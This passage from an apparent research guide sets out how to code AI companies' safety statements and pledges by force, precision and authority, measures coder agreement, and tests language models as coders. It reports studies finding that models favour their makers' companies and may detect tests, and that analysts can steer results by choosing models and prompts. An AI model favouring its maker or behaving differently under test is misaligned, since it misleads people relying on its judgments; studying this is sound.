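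**Precision.** Amodei wrote that Anthropic was committing to embedded evaluators "now". "Now" refers to when Anthropic made the promise, not when the evaluators would arrive, so Anthropic could have let the first team in a week or a year later without contradicting him. The statement therefore has two of the three details, because it specifies who will act and what they will do, but not when.

**Speaker authority.** Amodei published the essay on his personal website and wrote much of it in the first person ("I'm therefore proposing a three-step plan"), which suggests that he was giving his own view. But in the sentence about evaluators, he names Anthropic as the one making the commitment, and as chief executive he has the authority to commit the company. Coders should enter "company" for that sentence and "executive's own view" for the general argument. In Altman's post, they should likewise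 code "I agree" as "executive's own view" and "we will do the same" as "company".

**Type of silence.** Musk endorsed an essay that proposed embedded evaluators, but his statement, "Dario is right", doesn't mention them. General praise counts as support only for a document's main argument, because the speaker may never have considered the rest. The main argument here is that AI development should slow down, so Musk's entry on evaluators is "spoke on the topic but not the proposal".

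Amazon, Apple, Mistral and DeepSeek have no codes. The right entry for each is "not searched" until someone does a documented search. "Nothing found" would wrongly imply that one had been done, and a company's absence from a news round-up does not count as a search. A proper search would start from 12 September and use French as well as English for Mistral, and Chinese for DeepSeek.

### The replies in codes

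The codes here apply only to a coordinated slowdown, in which companies together limit how fast they improve their models. The precision column shows how many of the three details each statement includes.

| Speaker | Stance | Force | Condition or hedge | Precision | Authority | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Supports | Endorses | Government support for some forms | 1 | Own view | Names who would coordinate, but no speed or date |
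| Altman | Supports | Endorses | None | 0 | Own view | "I agree", and "we need" could mean anyone |
| Musk | Supports | Endorses | None | 0 | Own view | Approves of the essay's argument |
| Hassabis | Supports | Endorses | Hedge: details open | 0 | Own view | Approves of the direction only |
| Nadella | Mixed | Endorses | Broad representation | 0 | Company | Says Microsoft welcomes pacing, but rejects control by a few |
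| Zuckerberg | Opposes | None | None | – | Own view | Argues that each lab should set its own pace |
| Huang | Opposes | None | None | – | Own view | Argues that market forces are enough |

Nadella is the hardest to place because he could reasonably count as a supporter who attached a condition. But Amodei's plan starts with coordination among the few frontier companies, so Nadella was objecting to a central feature of it. His position, like that of organisations that would "support if amended", falls short of support for the plan as it stood.

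The codes for evaluator access are quite different.

| Speaker | Stance | Force | Condition | Precision | Authority | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Supports | Commits | None | 2 | Company | Names Anthropic and the kind of access |
| Altman | Supports | Commits | None | 2 | Company | "We will do the same" is about OpenAI's own conduct |
| Nadella | Supports | Endorses | None | 1 | Company | Likes the idea, but promises no access to Microsoft |
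| Musk, Hassabis, Zuckerberg, Huang | – | – | – | – | – | Spoke on the topic but not the proposal |

Nadella's entry is provisional because Huamani paraphrases his view of evaluators instead of quoting it. The four blank entries are based only on remarks that reporters quoted that week, and a longer search might fill some of them. Musk, for instance, had told the Economist in the summer that competitors should spend a week or two reviewing each other's new models. This is a form of outside scrutiny, but it needs a separate object because the reviewers would be rivals checking a finished model, not independent evaluators working inside the company.

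A company's decision to slow itself down is another separate object. Zuckerberg rejected the coordinated slowdown but said that Meta had delayed one of its own models. A coder with only one entry for "slowing down" would have to choose between recording his opposition and recording the delay. His statement about the delay is also a claim about conduct, so it has no force to code, and someone would have to check it against other evidence.

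The executives disagreed less about this object than about coordination. Amodei wanted companies to take "adequate time" to make their models safe, and Zuckerberg thought they already had every reason to do so. Huang also wanted companies to pace themselves, but his test, which a dangerous model could pass, was whether the market would appreciate the product.

### What a list of supporters hides

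A table with three columns, for supporters, opponents and people in between, would put Altman, Musk and Hassabis together under "Supporting". The table would record their stance on slowing down accurately, but it would not show that Altman had made a promise on behalf of his company and the other two had not.

Under the codes above, nobody vowed to limit the speed of development. Amodei and Altman promised to let evaluators in. The evaluators might find that a company was moving too fast, but the promise wouldn't oblige it to slow down. Musk and Hassabis made no promises. Berkowitz nevertheless ended his account of 12 September by calling it the day "when industry moguls vowed to limit themselves", though he was more careful earlier in the article, where he wrote that it remained to be seen whether the companies agreed on what "slow" meant.

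Separate codes also capture Hassabis's reservation. He and Musk each endorsed the essay in a single post, but Hassabis left himself room to reject any particular version of the plan. Musk expressed no reservation, but his post was only three words long, so it also leaves him plenty of room.

The codes still miss some useful context. Musk's endorsement was the most surprising of the three because he had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. Altman announced on the same day that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year, citing its safety work as a reason. Because delaying a share sale is expensive and posting a statement is not, the delay may be better evidence of seriousness than anything in his wording. It belongs in the dataset as conduct, under its own object.

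### The White House accord

On 29 September, Donald Trump met AI executives at the White House and published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, to mean AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Six companies signed: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the one-page text describes four layers of checks on the companies. Among them are independent oversight at board level and reviews by evaluators from outside the company.

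Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* reported that the document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It begins from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Under its first point, companies are to have "robust internal controls" that monitor what their models can do during training and deployment, and are to ensure that the models do not break into other systems in unintended ways. Under the second, an internal team makes sure that these controls work.

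Trump called the accord "morally binding". Like the Helsinki Final Act, it has no legal force, but that doesn't lower its code, which rates only what the signatories promised. They signed a document whose title describes it as a commitment, so "commits" is a reasonable code for the internal controls. Precision is low because the accord specifies who must act but gives outsiders no way to tell when a company's controls become "robust".

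Speaker authority is unusually clear. Sundar Pichai signed the statement for Alphabet, Google's parent company, and so bound Google, which Hassabis's post on 12 September had not done. Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI, and Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk and Huang signed for their own companies.

The accord changes only some of Meta's codes. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Zuckerberg told the White House meeting that the companies had agreed to several layers of auditing and controls. Meta's code for outside auditing therefore changes from blank to "commits". Meta should not get the same code for embedded evaluators, because an outside auditor may have far less access than an employee. Meta also remains coded as opposing a coordinated slowdown, because the accord's opening principle does not conflict with Zuckerberg's written argument two weeks earlier that each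 lab should take care of its own safety.

Amodei signed too, but he told reporters that the accord was only "a start". David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. Neither remark changes what the companies agreed to do. But Amodei's shows that signing should not count as approval of self-regulation on its own, and a coder can record it as a separate statement in favour of going further.

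### Two proposals in November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a five-part law for frontier AI. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, have them tested and audited, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how fast AI could improve itself and set a pace for frontier development in general. One idea was to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. This is more precise than anything in the September essay, which described a global speed limit only as a change from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast".

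The statement is still a proposal for legislators, so its force is coded as "endorses". *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sensibly discusses the five principles separately from Anthropic's voluntary actions. An executive who describes a strict law has not promised anything about what the company will do without one.

Amodei listed actions that Anthropic had already taken and called them "steps which we hope to formalize over time". Only the formalising was still to come, and "hope" hedges it, so the best code is "intends", with a hedge. He also wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, which is evidence about compliance with the September promise but doesn't change how strong the promise was.

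In another passage, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", so he opposes a pause but supports a slowdown. Anthropic had written in June that it expected to slow down or pause if rivals verifiably did the same. These statements don't strictly contradict each other, because a company can expect to join a pause that its chief executive thinks will never happen. But anyone citing the June essay as Anthropic's position on pausing should also cite the November one.

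The same passage contains the strongest verb in either of Amodei's essays. He wrote that he believed it was possible to build AI safely, and added in brackets, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Coders rate force as if the condition already held, so they code this as a commitment to stop. But the condition is Anthropic's own belief, which outsiders cannot observe. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If so, it is hard to know what evidence would change Amodei's mind.

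On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards to pass each one. The Next Web described the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick. They also said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

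That last remark expresses a preference between two outcomes and doesn't commit OpenAI to any conduct. The plan as a whole is an endorsement, because Altman and Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits but didn't promise that OpenAI would observe a limit if its rivals refused. The proposal is more precise than Altman's September reply because it names a measure, but it doesn't give a number for the limit.

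The Next Web's headline and Mowshowitz's section heading, "OpenAI Also Wants to Pace", attribute the plan to the company. But the rule is to choose the weaker reading, so the plan should stay coded as the executives' own view unless it is clearly worded as OpenAI's position.

| Statement | Object | Stance | Force | Condition or hedge | Precision | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accord, 29 September | Internal controls | Supports | Commits | None | 1 | Company |
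| Amodei, November | A law on frontier AI | Supports | Endorses | None | 1 | Own view |
| Amodei, November | Making Anthropic's voluntary steps formal | Supports | Intends | Hedge: "hope" | 1 | Company |
| Amodei, November | Stopping if AI can't be built safely | Supports | Commits | Anthropic's own belief | 2 | Company |
| Altman and Brockman, 30 November | Shared limits on capability | Supports | Endorses | Agreement among companies | 1 | Own view |

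On 4 December, LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and others had signed another joint pledge, the Dumfries House Principles. These ten principles for "responsible development" followed a meeting with King Charles III. Microsoft had not signed the White House accord. Coders should add new entries for the objects in the principles and leave the slowdown codes unchanged, because a promise to develop AI responsibly does not commit a company to slowing down.

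### Ranking the statements twice

Ranking by force alone is simple because there are only four steps, but it produces many ties. Ranking by the whole profile also has to account for conditions, precision and authority. There is no agreed way to weigh these against each other, so the second ranking below orders the statements by how easily an outsider could show that the speaker had gone back on them.

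The table includes every September and accord statement with a force code, and three of the November statements. It leaves out Amodei's draft law, which is a request for legislators to act.

| Statement | Rank by force | Rank by whole profile | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei on evaluator access | 1= | 1 | Describes the access and what the evaluators would do |
| Altman on evaluator access | 1= | 2 | OpenAI could give narrower access and still call it "the same" |
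| Six companies on internal controls | 1= | 3 | "Robust" has no stated test |
| Amodei on stopping if AI can't be built safely | 1= | 5 | Only Anthropic knows what it believes |
| Amodei on making voluntary steps formal | 5 | 4 | Hedged, but outsiders can see whether it happens |
| Nadella on evaluator access | 6= | 6 | Speaks for Microsoft about something a company can do alone |
| Altman and Brockman on capability limits | 6= | 7 | Names a measure, but depends on rivals agreeing |
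| Amodei on a coordinated slowdown | 6= | 8= | Most of the detail is about what others should do |
| Altman on a coordinated slowdown | 6= | 8= | Accepts slower progress, but not by any stated amount |
| Musk on a coordinated slowdown | 6= | 10= | Gives no detail that his later conduct could contradict |
| Hassabis on a coordinated slowdown | 6= | 10= | Leaves the details open |
| Nadella on a coordinated slowdown | 6= | 12 | Can withdraw support if too few groups have a say |

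Amodei's promise to stop is tied for first on force but ranks only fifth on the whole profile. It ranks below his hope to make Anthropic's voluntary steps formal, even though "we would stop" is much firmer than "we hope to". In a year, anyone will be able to check whether Anthropic has written those steps into its policies. But if Anthropic is still building AI then, that will show only that it still believes, or says it believes, that it can do so safely.

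Some people would reverse this order, and they could reasonably do so. Breaking a promise to stop would be far worse than failing to revise a policy, even if nobody could prove the breach. The order depends on whether the ranking should reflect how serious a breach would be or how visible.

The promises about evaluator access would take the top two places under any weighting of force, conditions, precision and authority, because they are at least as strong as every other statement on all four. Amodei's lead over Altman is less secure, because their codes are identical and Amodei ranks higher only for describing the evaluators' work at greater length.

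Zuckerberg and Huang have no entries of their own because opposing a slowdown commits them to nothing. But both signed the accord, which ranks third, on behalf of Meta and Nvidia. Hassabis's statement supporting a slowdown is joint tenth. Using this ranking to find out which executives most wanted slower AI development would therefore give a badly wrong answer, and the stance column is better suited to that question.

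## Whether coders agree

One careful coder could label Satya Nadella's reply to the September essay "mixed", and another could label it conditional support. A few disagreements like this are normal, but if they are common, a company's place in a ranking depends on who coded its statements. Researchers therefore have at least two people code the same texts separately and measure how well the codes match.

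### Why matching codes can mislead

Two coders can have a high rate of agreement without agreeing on a single commitment. Suppose each reads 100 company statements and marks five as containing a commitment, but they mark completely different ones. Their agreement is still 90 per cent, because neither marked the other 90 statements.

The statistician Jacob Cohen proposed a measure called kappa in 1960 to discount the agreement that chance alone would produce, as Banerjee (1999), in *Beyond kappa*, explains. The formula is:

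kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the coders would agree if they assigned codes at random but each used every code as often as they actually did. In the example, both would mark the same statement 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 per cent of the time, and both would leave it unmarked 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25 per cent of the time, so chance agreement is 90.5 per cent. The top of the formula is how far the coders' actual agreement exceeds chance, and the bottom is the most it could exceed chance. Here kappa is (0.900 − 0.905) ÷ 0.095, or about −0.05, which means the coders agreed slightly less often than they would have by chance.

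Kappa can also understate agreement when nearly all the answers are the same. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight people rated extracts from medical records. On one item they agreed 97 per cent of the time, but kappa was 0.027. In a guide for health researchers, McHugh says kappa is based on the assumption that coders guess, which well-trained coders may seldom do, and recommends calculating both kappa and percentage agreement. That is good advice for coding commitments too, since firm promises are rare in company statements.

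### The White House scores

The two researchers who scored companies for *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* agreed on 363 of 480 scores, or 75.6 per cent, which the paper calls "substantial agreement".

Kappa depends on how often each coder awarded a point. The paper gives only the final scores, so this estimate uses those instead. About 53 per cent of the final scores were 1s. If both coders awarded points at that rate, chance agreement was 0.533² + 0.467², or 50.2 per cent, and kappa was (0.756 − 0.502) ÷ 0.498, or about 0.51.

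The missing rates at which each coder awarded points probably matter little. If one coder awarded points 60 per cent of the time and the other 47 per cent, kappa would be about 0.52. If both awarded them 65 per cent of the time, it would be 0.46.

Richard Landis and Gary Koch published the most widely used scale in 1977. On it, a kappa from 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and "substantial" starts at 0.61. They gave no evidence for these cut-offs. McHugh is stricter, considering anything below 0.60 inadequate. By either standard, "substantial" is too generous a label for a kappa below 0.60.

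Some of the indicators were also easy to code. All 16 companies passed the one on reporting their models' capabilities, and none passed the one on helping citizens understand AI. Based on the published final scores, two coders who guessed using only each indicator's pass rate would agree about 69 per cent of the time. With that as the baseline for chance agreement, kappa would be only about 0.2. This is a very tough test, because knowing which indicators are easy is part of knowing the subject, but the result suggests that the coders agreed less on the indicators that separate the companies.

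Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreements mainly to ambiguous wording in the commitments and to how that wording applied to each company. They refined their criteria as disagreements came up, so the 75.6 per cent figure partly reflects unfinished criteria. Two new coders using the final criteria might agree more often.

### When a near miss is a small mistake

Plain kappa counts every disagreement equally. That seems wrong for force, because confusing "intends" with "commits" is a smaller mistake than confusing "none" with "commits". Weighted kappa counts a disagreement more heavily the more steps apart the two codes are.

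Suppose coders A and B rate the force of ten statements, using 0 for "none", 1 to 4 for the steps from "acknowledges" to "commits", and no number for silence.

| Statement | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Coder B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Coders A and B agree on seven statements out of ten. Multiplying A's rate for each code by B's and adding the products gives a chance agreement of 21 per cent, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.21) ÷ 0.79, or 0.62.

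The two codes differ by one step in all three disagreements, so the average distance between them across all statements is 0.3 steps. Shuffling the codes at random would give an average distance of 1.44 steps. Linearly weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.3 ÷ 1.44, or 0.79.

Krippendorff's alpha, named after the author of the content analysis textbook, works in a similar way:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

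Krippendorff's alpha can handle any number of coders and missing codes, so it suits large projects in which no coder reads every statement. For ordered categories, it measures the distance between two codes by how many of the coders' entries fall between them. Researchers commonly rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80, draw only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.80, and discard anything lower.

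The same ten pairs of codes can look mediocre or excellent, depending on the measure.

| Measure | Result | How it treats a bigger gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 70% | Same as a small one |
| Kappa | 0.62 | Same as a small one |
| Kappa with linear weights | 0.79 | Two steps count twice as much as one |
| Kappa with squared weights | 0.91 | Two steps count four times as much as one |
| Alpha for ordered categories | 0.90 | Depends on how often coders use the steps in between |

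Any choice of weights assumes distances between the steps, which are unknown, so an analyst should choose the measure before seeing the results.

The higher figure is appropriate when the analysis uses the whole order of categories and a one-step error does little harm, as when someone checks whether a company's statements have generally become firmer. It is not appropriate when the question is whether a company made a promise, because a one-step difference can change the answer. Coder A, for example, thinks statement 10 is a commitment, while coder B thinks it is only an intention.

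An analyst who reports the share of statements at "intends or higher" should measure the coders' agreement on whether each statement reaches that level. In the example, the coders agree on nine statements out of ten, and kappa is 0.80. On "commits" alone they also agree on nine, but kappa is 0.74. Ten statements are too few to trust any of these figures, and McHugh suggests at least 30.

### Where coders disagree

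Vague wording is hard to code consistently, even when coders are judging only how vague it is. *Automatic Detection of Vague Words and Sentences in Privacy Policies* (2018) reports on sentences from 100 website privacy policies, which annotators rated from 1 (clear) to 5 (extremely vague). Three or more annotators gave the same score for 47.2 per cent of the sentences, and four or more for only 12.5 per cent. The study calls this a reasonable degree of agreement, and some of the disagreements may have been small. But coders who can't agree on how vague "where appropriate" is will also struggle to agree on how much it weakens a promise.

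Coders also disagree about corporate reports. In *Multi-Task Learning for Features Extraction in Financial Annual Reports* (2024), 13 annotators labelled 48 sentences. One task was to decide whether a sentence concerned environmental, social or governance matters. All 13 agreed on 28 per cent of the sentences. That is a strict measure, because one dissenter counts as disagreement, but alpha was also low, at 0.43, even though the task was one of the two with the best agreement.

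Agreement between coders depends on a statement's subject as well as its wording. In *Environmental, Social and Governance Sentiment Analysis on Slovene News* (2026), economics students coded whether news articles were positive or negative about companies. Their agreement was close to 0.8 on environmental matters, 0.4 on social matters and 0.2 on governance. Most AI safety statements are closer to governance, since they concern how a company makes decisions and who checks those decisions.

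Coders can also disagree about nested conditions. In Anthropic's June essay, one coder might count verification systems and rivals' conduct as two conditions, while another might treat verification as part of the condition about rivals. A rule that coders list every required event before choosing any code would prevent much of this.

Ambiguity about whom a speaker represents is harder to deal with, because even with a better rule, coders can't tell whether Altman's "we" meant OpenAI or the whole industry. They can agree to record the weaker reading, which would make their coding consistent, but that reading could still be wrong.

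Studies should report reliability separately for each field of the codebook. Coders may agree almost perfectly on the object of a statement but often disagree about who it binds, and an average would hide that disagreement.

### Pilot rounds and hidden names

A pilot round can reveal bad rules and struggling coders before they affect the main dataset. In the Slovene study, each of 24 students received 40 articles, including ten that everyone coded. The researchers compared the students' codes with an expert's and dropped the work of six students whose agreement was low.

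Dropping coders is sometimes necessary, but it can also hide a bad rule. If six of 24 coders read "we aim to" differently from the expert, the codebook may need another example. It's better to discuss the disagreements, revise the rules and then test the coders on new statements. Testing them on the old ones would partly measure how well they remember the discussion.

Coders can also agree because they share a prejudice. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017), in *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, gave ten coders 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos and attached party names at random. Coders read a statement as more favourable to immigration if it carried the Greens' name, and as less favourable if it carried the name of the far-right Freedom Party. The original abstract states the Freedom Party effect the other way round, but a later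 replication reproduces the results as described here. The names of the two mainstream parties had no clear effect. Coders seemed to rely on the names when a statement was ambiguous.

Company names could influence how coders rate AI statements. A coder who thinks of Anthropic as cautious may read its "we expect that we would" as nearly a promise, and read the same words from Meta as an evasion. If both coders shared that view, kappa would be high even though their ratings partly reflected the companies' reputations.

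Researchers can hide a company's identity from coders by replacing names before coding starts. For example, "Sam Altman" becomes "the chief executive of Company X", which keeps the information coders need to judge the speaker's authority. Product names and the titles of safety policies also have to be removed. Blind coding won't work for statements that coders recognise anyway, but those are a small share of what companies publish.

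### Language models as coders

Language models can code thousands of statements in an afternoon and usually give the same answer when asked twice, but consistent answers can still be wrong. *LLMs as annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2025) repeated the Austrian experiment with two OpenAI models and two from Meta, running every statement ten times. Most of the alphas between runs of the same model were around 0.8 or higher, and those for Meta's models were close to 1. The models' average alphas against the human coders were only 0.43 to 0.56.

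Party names also affected the models' codes more than people's. The Greens' name raised the chance of a "positive" code by 13.9 percentage points, and the Freedom Party's raised the chance of a "negative" one by 17.2 points. The names of mainstream parties also affected the models' codes, but not the human coders'. Telling the models to ignore the party did not remove the bias. On less divisive subjects, Vallejo Vera and Driggers found no systematic differences between the parties' names, so the bias may be worst on subjects where everybody already knows what each side is supposed to think, and slowing down AI is becoming one of them.

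Individual errors can matter because they often don't cancel out. In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues had 18 models redo 37 coding tasks from 21 published social science studies. They used the models' codes to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos are further to the right on economics than another's. They compared each conclusion with the one the original human codes supported.

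About 31 per cent of the conclusions were wrong with the best models, and about half were wrong with the smallest. Conclusions picked at random would have been wrong about 62 per cent of the time. Error rates ranged from 5 per cent for detecting humour to more than 65 per cent for some models on tasks such as classifying ideology. Coding commitments is probably more like classifying ideology than detecting humour. Results close to the threshold of statistical significance were the least reliable, with error rates approaching 70 per cent.

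A dishonest analyst could do far more damage by trying several models and prompts and reporting only the convenient result. Where the human codes showed no real difference between two groups, Baumann and colleagues could produce a statistically significant one in 94.4 per cent of cases. Where there was a real difference, they could hide it in 98.1 per cent of cases and reverse it in 68.3 per cent. Using only the seven best models, they could still produce a false difference in 69.7 per cent of cases. Someone who wanted to show that one AI company's promises were firmer than another's would have a good chance of finding a model and prompt that produced that result.

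Careful prompting helped honest analysts surprisingly little. Prompt style accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in risk that the researchers could explain. Tasks with high agreement among human coders could still be risky for models.

These models are now old, though GPT-4o was among the strongest of them. The best systems of late 2026 are far more capable and probably make fewer coding errors. But on some tasks where the older models were very accurate, with F1 scores above 0.93, the conclusions still had error rates above 50 per cent. A better model therefore doesn't guarantee reliable conclusions. Analysts should choose the model and prompt in advance, publish both, and report the results from every combination they tried.

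### Correcting a model with hand-coded statements

People can hand-code a random sample of the statements and use it to correct the model's results for the rest. Suppose a model codes 2,000 statements and labels 40 per cent of them as commitments. People then code a random 200 of them without seeing the model's answers. The model labels 84 of those 200 as commitments (42 per cent), and the people label 60 (30 per cent).

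In the sample, the model overstated commitments by 12 percentage points. Subtracting 12 points from the model's overall figure of 40 per cent gives a corrected estimate of 28 per cent. This is the simplest case of design-based supervised learning, one of the two correction methods that Baumann and colleagues tested. It works even if the model's errors all run in one direction, as long as the analyst knows each statement's chance of being sampled and that chance is never zero.

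Hand-coding only the statements that look difficult breaks this rule, because the model's errors on those are a poor guide to its errors on the rest. The other method, confidence-driven inference, does oversample statements that the model is likely to get wrong, but it then adjusts for the oversampling.

The gain in precision can be modest. If the people and the model disagreed on 36 of the 200 statements they both coded, the corrected estimate, which also uses the model's codes for the other 1,800, would have a margin of error of about 5.4 points, compared with 6.0 for the hand-coded sample alone.

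Baumann and colleagues found a similar trade-off. The corrections brought false findings down to the expected level but raised the rate of missed findings by up to 60 percentage points. The false-finding rate was about 10 per cent with just 100 human codes and no model codes, and 30 to 40 per cent when human and model codes were mixed without correction.

For a few dozen statements about a slowdown, it makes more sense for people to code all of them than to use a model. A model becomes useful when someone wants to code every blog post, interview and policy that ten companies have published since 2023. Even then, the correction only moves the results towards what the human coders would have said, which is an unreliable standard if the kappa between them is 0.5.

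### Whether a model goes easy on its maker

The companies whose statements need coding also make the best models for coding them. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Other models then graded how favourable each answer was. A partiality score of 1 means a model was entirely favourable to its maker and entirely unfavourable to the other companies, and 0 means it treated them alike.

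| Maker | Partiality | Clear evidence of bias? |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | Yes |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | No |
| Meta | −0.003 | No |
| Google | −0.011 | No |

The newest models were the least biased at all four companies whose models showed a clear bias. That could be real progress, or the newer models may have been better at detecting tests. Finke and Casper could not tell whether the companies had intended the bias.

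The models that graded the answers showed no such bias. They were not given the name of the company whose model wrote each answer, so they could have identified it only from the text. This is encouraging for blind coding, although grading an answer about a news story differs from coding a promise.

Telling a model which product it is can also bias its ratings. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers assigned models a product identity and asked them to assess job candidates and software. In 20 of 24 tests, the models rated the option that matched their assigned identity significantly higher. An analyst should therefore leave the model's name out of the instructions and the company's name out of the statement.

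Swapping company names tests for this bias directly. The analyst takes a set of statements, makes one copy that names Anthropic and another that names OpenAI, and has each model code both copies in separate sessions. Invented results might look like this:

| Model doing the coding | "Commits" when the name is Anthropic | "Commits" when the name is OpenAI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, made by Anthropic | 46% | 40% | 6 points |
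| GPT, made by OpenAI | 44% | 41% | 3 points |

Both models give Anthropic's name more credit, so some of Claude's 6-point gap may reflect Anthropic's general reputation. The 3-point difference between the models' gaps suggests partiality, but either Claude may be favouring Anthropic or GPT may be favouring OpenAI. Testing a third model from a company outside the comparison would help. If its gap were 3 points, like GPT's, Claude would more likely be the partial one.

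*Value Leakage* (2026) tested whether attaching different companies' names to a post changed models' forecasts. It asked them how likely language models were to lead to artificial general intelligence by 2035. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 gave the same estimates whether the name was OpenAI or another company's. This is reassuring about those two models, but the test used three paraphrases of a single post and did not ask them to judge a promise.

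Bias in a company's favour can raise or lower the commitment code. A model biased towards its maker might code a new pledge as "commits", which would make the company look serious. It might also code an old, broken pledge as "intends", which would make it look as if the company had broken nothing. A name-swap test should therefore include pledges that companies later dropped, and check them separately from new ones.

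Well-known statements make poor test material, because a model may remember that Amodei wrote "We must slow the pace" even when the statement is attributed to someone else. Obscure or invented statements work better. For the real dataset, Finke and Casper suggest that researchers use models from more than one company, or no models at all, when the topic is political. If models from two rival companies disagree about a pledge by either company, a person should read it.

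## Whether firmly worded AI pledges were kept

Even perfect agreement among coders about how firm a promise is doesn't show whether the company will keep it. To learn that, researchers have to compare old statements with what happened later. Political scientists have done this for thousands of election pledges, but for AI companies there are only a handful of usable cases, and the results are mixed.

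### What election pledges can show

Thomson, Royed and colleagues checked more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries in *The Fulfillment of Parties’ Election Pledges* (2017). The more detailed figures here come from Thomson and colleagues' 2016 manuscript, which covers 18,743 pledges from 54 campaigns.

To count as a pledge, a statement had to commit the party to an action or outcome that researchers could test. "We will ensure that our government shows respect for families" did not count, despite the "will", because nobody could check whether it had happened. "We support" and "we favor" did count, as long as the party backed something testable without reservation. In the codebook's terms, the study required precision but grouped statements of different force together.

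The researchers then used laws, budgets and other records to rate each pledge as fully, partially or not fulfilled. In a test on 40 pledges, pairs of researchers gave the same rating 93 per cent of the time. They all worked from evidence that a country specialist had already gathered, so this figure doesn't show whether they would have found the same evidence. Agreement was lower when identifying pledges, averaging 74 per cent among nine researchers who read the same Canadian manifesto.

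Parties that went on to govern fulfilled 59 per cent of their pledges at least partially. The rate was 86 per cent in Britain, where every government in the sample was a single party with a majority. Sharing power made the biggest difference. Other things being equal, the odds that a party in a majority coalition would fulfil a pledge were about a third of those for a party governing alone with a majority. If the single party had an 80 per cent chance of fulfilling a pledge, the coalition party would have about a 58 per cent chance. Parties were also more likely to fulfil pledges when the economy grew and when they had more time in office.

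Thomson and colleagues did not test whether firmness of wording affects pledge fulfilment, so their results can't show whether parties keep "we will" pledges more often than "we support" pledges. They did find that governing parties fulfilled 89 per cent of their pledges to leave things as they were, compared with 56 per cent of their other pledges. An AI company that promises to continue what it already does will therefore probably keep that promise, however firmly it is worded.

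Counting all pledges equally can also hide whether the major ones were kept. The Week's *Do politicians keep their promises?* describes a study in which Britain's Conservatives kept 69 per cent of their 2017 pledges, but only 48 per cent when the researchers gave more weight to the pledges voters cared about most. For example, the government made maps of school buildings available to parents but missed its target for net migration.

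### Anthropic's promise to pause

The best-documented AI case is the promise to pause in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) wrote, "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". This applied whenever the company could build more capable models but could not meet the safety requirements for them. The statement is coded as "commits", the speaker is the company, and Anthropic would judge for itself whether the condition was met.

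Other parts of the 2023 text made the promise look serious. Anthropic said it would manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It could loosen the rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state racing towards an imminent catastrophe, but only after consulting governments. It also ruled out giving a model a lower risk rating just because competitors' models were equally dangerous, since that could start a "race to the bottom". Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement on the British government's safety proposals, called the pause commitment perhaps the "most notable aspect" of the policy.

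The second version, released in October 2024, broadened the emergency exception into a general escape clause, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a comparison published by the research organisation GovAI. The clause remained in a footnote to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" for itself if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards and this posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the total risk, which is close to the argument it had rejected in 2023. The main text still contained a firm "we will pause training", so a coder who skipped the footnotes would have recorded no change.

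Anthropic rewrote its whole scaling policy in February 2026. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and moves the most demanding safeguards into the recommendations.

| | September 2023 | March 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key words | "we commit to pause" | "we will pause training until" | "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
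| When Anthropic must hold back | Its safeguards lag behind its models | A model in training needs stricter security that isn't ready | It has a clear lead, or all its close rivals have strong safeguards that it can't yet match |
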